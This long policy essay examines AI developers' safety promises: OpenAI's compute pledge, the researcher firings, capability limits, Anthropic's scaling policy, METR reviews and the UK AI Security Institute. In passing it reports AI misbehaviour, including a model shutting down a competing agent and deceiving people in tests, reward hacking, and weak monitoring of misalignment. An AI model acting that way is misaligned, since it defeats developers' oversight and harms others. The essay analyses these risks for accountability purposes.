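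OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Altman then wrote that the commitment was for "at least 20%" and covered safety efforts "across the entire company", according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Neither said how much computing power OpenAI had used so far.

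OpenAI was right that it hadn't promised all the compute to one team. But safety work across the whole company covers much more than superintelligence alignment. In 2023 OpenAI described the new research as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, including misuse and bias. If OpenAI counted that existing work toward the promise, much of the 20% might not be new, as in the invented example of Larch's fund.

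### How outsiders could check such a promise

The share of a company's published research that concerns safety is the easiest measure of its safety effort, but it can overstate that effort because companies decide what to publish and have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret. If a laboratory completes 100 projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the others, safety makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its projects. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data on the pace of Anthropic's research. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company redacted a lot of the report, partly because the details could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

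Staff counts are less selective, but they depend on how a company organises its teams. OpenAI once had a Preparedness team that worked on catastrophic risks. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had since distributed this work across several teams (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The number of people on safety teams would fall whether OpenAI had cut the work or only moved it. A headcount also doesn't measure whether researchers have the resources they need. Superalignment had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, and a count would have missed their shortage of chips.

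Spending breakdowns are the closest match to what OpenAI promised. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it counted as capability work anything that advanced safety and capability equally. A company that counted such work as safety would report a higher percentage for the same research.

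This 6% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 20%, because it is a share of research compute and leaves out the compute that serves customers. If research used half of Anthropic's compute, safety would get 3% of the total. The 6% also covers only one week and relies on Anthropic's own classification. News reports differ on what a related figure, 12%, measures. The Indian Express reported that safety's share rose to 12% in research done by AI, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the 12% as the share of all research compute that AI-driven research used. Breakdowns of compute also leave out grants to outsiders, such as OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, a British research fund.

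Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI, describes estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for research and for running models. The estimates include both rented and owned compute. They could be used to calculate the share that goes to safety, but only the company knows how much compute safety work receives.

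Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way for companies to prove how they divide their compute:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including how long it ran, what kind of chip it used, who ran it and what it was for.
2. It weights the hours by type of chip, so that an hour on an old chip counts for less than an hour on a new one.
3. It classifies each job as capability research or something else.
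4. It publishes the totals.

The weighting would address the complaint that Superalignment got the worst chips. Dean and Larsen warn that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but they think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean six percentage points of total compute, auditors could tell whether a team had received 20% or 2%, but might not be able to distinguish 2% from 5%.

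Somebody independent would still have to inspect the logs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and let them monitor figures such as how it divides its compute, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. If OpenAI had accepted evaluators like these in 2023, they could have reported the shortfall within months, provided OpenAI had first decided what the 20% meant.

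### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

The public learned about the shortfall from current and former employees. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, which then made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. How a company treats safety researchers who talk to outsiders therefore affects whether anyone can check its promises.

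OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had pressed for more caution. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni wanted companies to avoid designs that let models reason without writing down their steps, because people read the written steps to catch misbehaviour. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

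*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, gives both accounts in detail. On 1 September the technology news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with the Hugging Face investigation. They asked the three OpenAI researchers to unlock their phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Greenblatt. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

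OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It did not publish its evidence.

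The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak said he was told, without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he had removed company secrets from his proposal and had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt. OpenAI told Wang she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Wang said she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, had opened one sensitive message by mistake and had reported it immediately.

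Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this record which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company can have a real interest in protecting its model designs and also enforce its rules more strictly against its critics. It would help to know how OpenAI has treated employees outside its safety teams who used Signal or opened the wrong email. An earlier case doesn't provide that comparison because it also involved a safety researcher. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

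The dismissals could discourage other staff whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns, although he is not a neutral witness. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion with safety researchers elsewhere. OpenAI said it agreed, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would have said so in any case. OpenAI has since provided stronger evidence by describing a pilot in which researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. This counts against Korbak's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end such partnerships, but METR said that the company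 had redacted some of the findings.

### From a share of compute to a limit on ability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of promise in Altman and Brockman's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). OpenAI wants all developers to have the same limits so that cautious ones don't fall behind, and cited the cost of its own training pause that September.

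In Gan's model of three laboratories, a common limit on compute reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than a larger safety share did. However, OpenAI's limit would apply to what models can do, which is harder to measure than compute.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the main measure, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and perplexity measures how well it does so on average, with lower scores being better. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of 25%, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

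Pachocki also published OpenAI's past results, although they show competitors where the company stands. This proposal is more credible than the 2023 promise because OpenAI gave up some secrecy at the start.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well, such as writing code or solving science problems.

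ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone might push them toward more reinforcement learning. Such a limit could make AI less safe, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what its developers want if the rewards are flawed.

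These objections apply mainly to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements". Comparing companies would also be difficult because, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, scores depend on the data and on how each company splits text into tokens. An outside evaluator would probably have to test every model on the same unpublished text and correct for differences in tokenization.

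Kaplan would rather combine several checks. Developers would measure models' abilities once all their training is finished, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up research. They would also let in outside auditors and wait before using a new model to help build its successor. An auditor could verify the waiting period from dated records, without deciding what counts as safety research.

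## Anthropic's attempt to make competitors copy its safety policy

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. In September 2023 the company published the Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework under which it would stop building stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic wanted other companies to copy this promise, whereas OpenAI's promise of computing power concerned only its own research. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top".

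### The argument and the main objection

Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, an essay for investors, reconstructs most of the argument, and Anthropic's own posts supply the rest:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not careful developers take part.
2. A careful developer should therefore be among the leaders, where it can hire good safety researchers and speak to governments with authority.
3. If it sells safe products at the frontier, it proves that safeguards are affordable, and its practices can become the standard.
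4. Rivals adopt those practices because customers, staff and regulators come to expect them.

Amodei considers the second premise very important. In a reply to critics, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he wrote that the strategy is far more effective when the company using it is at the frontier. Anthropic also wanted the policy to make its own teams build safeguards faster, by having them treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model (Anthropic, 2026).

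Critics object that people who feared an AI race have repeatedly founded companies that joined it. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about Google controlling advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Both companies became well-funded competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest, based on a model, that splitting the same resources among more firms is dangerous.

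To stay at the frontier, a developer has to keep advancing it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos model as having an unprecedented ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. If that is correct, Anthropic was the first to build this dangerous capability, despite having warned about such capabilities.

It is unclear how much slower AI would have developed without Anthropic, because its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and sped up its work, and its investors might have funded a different laboratory. But outsiders can check whether Anthropic's rivals copied its policy and whether the policy changed any products. If neither happened, Anthropic's founding added a competitor but brought little benefit.

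### How the policy worked in 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled the policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) required stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A catastrophe meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

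Testers had to judge what a model could help with if it never refused, because a thief could retrain a stolen model to stop refusing for less than 1% of the original training cost.

Anthropic designed its tests to trigger at a sixth of the "effective compute" at which a model would become dangerous. Effective compute is a measure of training that counts better techniques as well as more computing power. Anthropic promised to test whenever it had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the tests should trigger at 100. A model that passes at 99 units faces its next test by 396, well short of 600.

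If a test triggered, Anthropic had to take one of these steps:

- If the next level's security was ready, switch it on and continue training.
- If it was not ready, pause training and find out whether the test had been too strict.
- If the model really was close to the next level, wait until that level's security was in place.
- If the model had already passed the threshold, lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

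Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe.

Anthropic (2026) admits that it did not follow every detail of the policy in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and did not design one set of tests around the sixfold margin. It considered the added risk minimal.

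### One threshold, from test to safeguard

The clearest case of the policy affecting a product is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The policy's threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological weapons, among others.

Anthropic asked participants to plan how to acquire a bioweapon, some with Claude Opus 4's help and some with only the internet. According to Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025), the plans made with the model's help scored 2.53 times as high. Anthropic judged this too close to the threshold to rule out that the model had crossed it. Under the rules by then in force, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards unless it could show that a model was safely below the threshold, so the uncertain result was enough to require them.

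Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes safeguards that use classifiers, separate AI programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of material about weapons. The classifiers are meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", which would let an attacker extract one dangerous step after another, rather than to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

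Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, two people have to approve access to them, and the company limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. If a model's weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes a day could leave unnoticed, a thief would need 100 days to copy them. (These figures are invented.)

The evidence that the policy caused these changes is fairly good. Anthropic had named the danger and the response 20 months earlier. It released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, without the stricter safeguards after concluding that the model did not need them. It also says it developed the classifiers to comply with the policy. A cautious company might have guarded against bioweapons without a published policy, but probably not on the same schedule or to the same standard.

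The safeguards do not seem to have delayed the release. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started preparing them before any model required them. The policy was meant to achieve this, since a developer that prepares early does not have to pause.

However, Anthropic adjusted the policy shortly before the release. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it dropped that promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company for releasing an ASL-3 model without a public definition of ASL-4. About a week before the release, Anthropic also changed the policy so that it no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model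 weights, reasoning that the few employees capable of doing so did not add much risk.

### What happened to the promise to pause

The promise to pause grew weaker as the policy changed.

| Version | When Anthropic promised to stop or delay | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | – |
| October 2024 | Whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, judged on all the evidence instead of tests fixed in advance | Fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early |
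| February 2026 | For highly capable models, if it is clearly in the lead or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards | A careful company that pauses alone may leave careless ones in front |
| April 2026 | The same, with a statement that it may also pause in other cases | Readers had found the wording unclear |

In 2023 Anthropic made an unconditional promise: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called itself a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

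Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe. Neither promise covers a close race with one careless rival, which people who worry about racing fear most. In that case, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promises only that the company "would strongly consider pausing".

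Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it could not tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, but those results did not establish whether they were dangerous. By the time a long laboratory trial finished, stronger models were available. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

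These reasons are plausible, but the timing makes it hard to know how much each one mattered. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The timing is consistent with Anthropic sincerely concluding that the rule was unworkable, or with it avoiding a burdensome rule that was about to apply.

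Some people felt misled. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that it was easy to believe the policy bound Anthropic to pause and that the company is responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times. The same commenter had earlier believed that Anthropic had promised not to advance AI capabilities, though many employees disputed that it had made such a promise.

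Anthropic argues that it would have been worse to keep the promise on paper by defining the later levels so loosely that any company could meet them. Instead it took on new duties that it expects to fulfil whatever its rivals do. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and publicly grades itself against a list of safety goals. It must also get an outside review when a risk report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. These duties make the company easier to check but don't require it to stop.

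### Whether rivals copied the policy

Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". The critic thezvi also credits Anthropic with this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The order of events is consistent with this, although Google took longer than "a few months" suggests.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy |
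| Autumn 2023 | The British government urges companies to adopt "responsible capability scaling" |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and days later 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promise to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework and xAI a draft, as the deadline set in Seoul arrives |
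| 2025 | California, New York and the European Union adopt rules or codes that call for published frameworks |

The first three frameworks had the same basic design. Each company listed dangerous abilities, tested its models for them, and tied higher levels of ability to stronger safeguards. OpenAI graded each danger from low to critical, while Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" for each one.

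Similar designs do not prove that other companies copied Anthropic. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, with originating responsible scaling policies and helping to write its own. Other companies could also have taken the idea from ARC Evals. Governments were encouraging such policies too, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomes the British government's support. Dubach adds that large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure might have developed similar frameworks independently.

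The evidence for copying is strongest for OpenAI, which acted before any company had promised to publish a framework, although Britain had been asking for such policies that autumn. The promise made in Seoul better explains why Meta and xAI published their frameworks, since both did so just as it fell due. But Z.ai, a Chinese developer that made the same promise under its former name, Zhipu, still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June 2026.

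Anthropic may have had more influence through laws than through competition. Amodei says it played a key role in California's SB 53 and wanted a stronger version than the one that passed. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, so a rival has to comply even if no customer cares. But the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin points out that Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. He also criticises the company for meeting its legal duties with a separate document that is weaker than its own safety policy and doesn't restrict how it uses models internally. Amodei says the separate document is necessary for flexibility, but concedes that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

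Companies have also copied retreats from safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, some by making them depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later Anthropic made its own promise depend on rivals, moving closer to OpenAI's position on this point.

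Some safety practices have spread, as well as written policies. Anthropic reports that other companies now use classifiers against bioweapons, and OpenAI activated biological safeguards for its ChatGPT agent two months after Claude Opus 4 came out. Both companies' models were reaching similar abilities at about that time, so OpenAI might have activated the safeguards under its own framework anyway. In early 2026 Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a trial assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside their companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A shared outside assessment is closer to what Anthropic hoped for than a set of similar policies, because the companies don't assess their own risk.

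### How the companies compared in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. The evidence came from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered.

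Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the six areas, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Points | Change since Winter 2025 | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | none | B- |
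| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | down from C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | none | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | up from D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | down from D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | none | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | down from D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | down from D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | new | F |

Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six areas. The other companies were not catching up, although a race to the top should make them do so. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. Changes in the grading may explain some of the fall. The institute added indicators for serious incidents and military work, and the panel gained a member.

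The top four companies' frameworks are similar, which fits with them having converged. But the panel found that such frameworks often lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision on who can stop a release. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The institute campaigns to slow AI development. It organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute or not answering its questions, though the experts who set the grades were free to give these indicators little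 weight.

Like the White House scores, the index depends heavily on what companies disclose. The institute says it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights and has to assume that their official reports are true. Anthropic publishes more than most, so part of its lead may come from openness rather than from safer models.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

METR went further than the index by examining Anthropic's safety argument itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that staff used. The company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one test, Mythos 5 shut down a competing AI agent.

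Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

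If limited ability keeps the risk low, a more capable model could be dangerous even if Anthropic kept all its current safeguards. METR's verdict means that several years of the policy had not yet produced safeguards that METR would rely on against misalignment, in which models act against their developers' wishes. The verdict doesn't cover the classifiers against bioweapons, which may still be useful.

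The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. METR also helped to invent the policy, so it might be sympathetic to Anthropic's approach, which makes its criticism more persuasive.

METR had much more access for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets its own thresholds and had redefined the one for automated research on 8 July. Under the new definition, a model doesn't cross it if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady, which Anthropic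 argued might happen.

### What the policy did to other products

Anthropic's own list of the policy's successes includes stronger safeguards but no paused training run or delayed release. The policy seems to have affected products mostly by restricting what the models will do.

The most visible restrictions are on biology. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will block many harmless requests so that they miss as few dangerous ones as possible. Amodei, a biologist by training, writes that biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are, and that months of work have not solved the problem. Customers notice the restrictions, so the policy clearly affects the product. It is harder to tell whether the policy prevents harm. Anthropic reports blocking potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons, but nobody can know whether those attempts would have succeeded.

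Anthropic also had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. It first gave them to selected partners, who used them to find and fix weaknesses in software. Amodei estimates that the company lost a significant part of a lead of several months through this delay. However, the policy did not require it. The February 2026 version sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic's managers were cautious than that a written rule constrained them.

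### Whether safety wins customers

The last premise of the race to the top depends partly on customers rewarding safety. In 2023 Anthropic compared its policy to testing cars and aircraft before sale, which it said "ultimately benefits customers". Its sales have since grown very quickly, and its customers include insurers and drug companies, which have good reasons to avoid unreliable software.

Growth alone doesn't show that safety attracted these companies to Claude. Dubach argues that they chose it after comparing products in the ordinary way, and that developers came for its coding tool. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would need contracts that mention safety, or examples of buyers who chose Claude even though a rival's model performed better. Neither Anthropic nor Dubach offers such evidence. Reliability is also different from protection against catastrophes. An insurer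 benefits from a model that makes fewer mistakes, but gains little from a classifier that stops someone else from making a weapon.

The limited evidence about individual sales mostly suggests that Anthropic's restrictions lose it business. Amodei says competitors sometimes win over biology customers by advertising more permissive models. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop its ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused and lost a contract, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic also gives up business by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

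A focus on safety may help a company more with hiring. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and joined Anthropic in the same month. Losing people like him could give a rival a reason to treat safety researchers better, but OpenAI responded by defending its approach.

Amodei lists these costs to prove that Anthropic is sincere, and they are good evidence of that, but they also give competitors a reason not to follow. A rival that sees Anthropic lose biologists as customers because of its classifiers has a commercial incentive to keep its own filters loose, unless a law makes every company bear the same cost.

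## British public money for model testing and alignment research

Anthropic pays for its own safeguards and decides how hard to test them. Since 2023 the British government has funded its own laboratory to test the leading companies' models, and it now also runs a fund for alignment research. The laboratory cannot give companies orders, so it can change products only through the evidence it produces.

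### How the institute began

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street in 2023. He recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. His government put an initial £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November.

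The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) tasked the institute with minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced models, do safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. Companies were doing most of the testing themselves, and nobody outside could verify their results. Some tests also require secret knowledge, for example about weapons, that only governments have. No company could run those tests alone, which is a good argument that public money would fund testing that would not otherwise happen.

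### What the new name changed

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the laboratory the AI Security Institute. He said its work "won't change". But the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would gain a team on criminal misuse. Ten days later Kyle said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

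Bias was one of the institute's original stated priorities. McKeon (2025) pointed out in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* that Sunak had promised the institute would explore social harms "like bias and misinformation" as well as the most extreme risks. The table compares the 2023 plans with the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published under its new name.

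| Subject | Plans in November 2023 | Agenda after the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, and biological and chemical weapons | Test how much models help attackers | The same, with more than 80 automated hacking tests |
| Loss of control | Test whether models can deceive people or copy themselves | The same, with 50 tasks on self-copying |
| Persuasion and manipulation | One of several effects on society to test | A research area of its own |
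| Other effects on society | Psychological harm, privacy and democracy | How society copes with widespread use of AI |
| Crime | Mainly cybercrime | A team that works with the Home Office on many kinds of crime |
| Bias and discrimination | Test models for biased answers | Not among the listed risks |

The institute's publications suggest that its work on bias had declined before its name changed. Its early findings, in February 2024, included racial bias in image generators. Its May 2024 results for five unnamed models covered chemistry and biology, hacking, the ability to act as agents, and safeguards, but not bias. That autumn, the institute and its American counterpart tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, again without testing for bias.

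The renamed AI Security Institute still works on much the same subjects. Its featured work now includes a comparison of how well different models can hack and a study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people. It also continued a grant programme it had announced in 2024. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 winning projects, each receiving up to £200,000 to protect systems such as hospitals and financial markets.

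The clearest addition is the work on crime. Researchers wrote a large set of requests for criminal help, such as how to hide embezzlement from auditors, and measured how often models gave substantial answers. They pass the results to developers, who can use them when training models to refuse such requests.

So the new label made a small difference, but mostly described choices the institute had already made. Critics still had reason to object, because the announcement made the institute less likely to return to working on bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, who warned that ignoring bias could turn the public against AI. Kyle replied that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI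 Safety Institute transition* (2025) instead criticised the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI.

### Where the extra £120 million came from

By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The Indian Express put the government's total backing at £360 million. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but gave no period for the money. It would raise the institute's annual budget by about 61% if spread over three years, or about 36% over five.

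HM Treasury argued that Britain would gain economically from AI only if it could withstand the threats AI creates. Ministers had made much the same argument before. In 2023 they said that safer AI would lead more people to adopt it, and in 2025 they said that the renamed institute would raise public confidence and so help the economy grow. Because the argument hardly changed in three years, it can't explain why the budget rose in the third.

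The year's incidents explain the funding better. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the money to growing concern after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused security incidents during tests. The same Budget set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), so ministers clearly had such incidents in mind. Websites around the world shut down on 22 October after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a common programming language, but this was probably too late to have caused the announcement two days later.

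The technology trade association techUK noted in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that it had also asked for more funding for the institute. Technology companies might welcome a public body that tests models but has no power to block them.

The United States also took the word "safety" out of its institute's name in 2025. The American institute will receive about $10 million this year, roughly a ninth of what the British one gets. Such different budgets after similar name changes suggest that the name had little to do with the funding.

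### How testing changes a model

The institute tests models partly to inform governments and partly to help developers fix them, as the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains. When the second purpose works, the process has five steps:

1. The developer gives the testers access, often before release. This can include unfinished safeguards, documents about how they work, and a version of the model that never refuses, which shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed.
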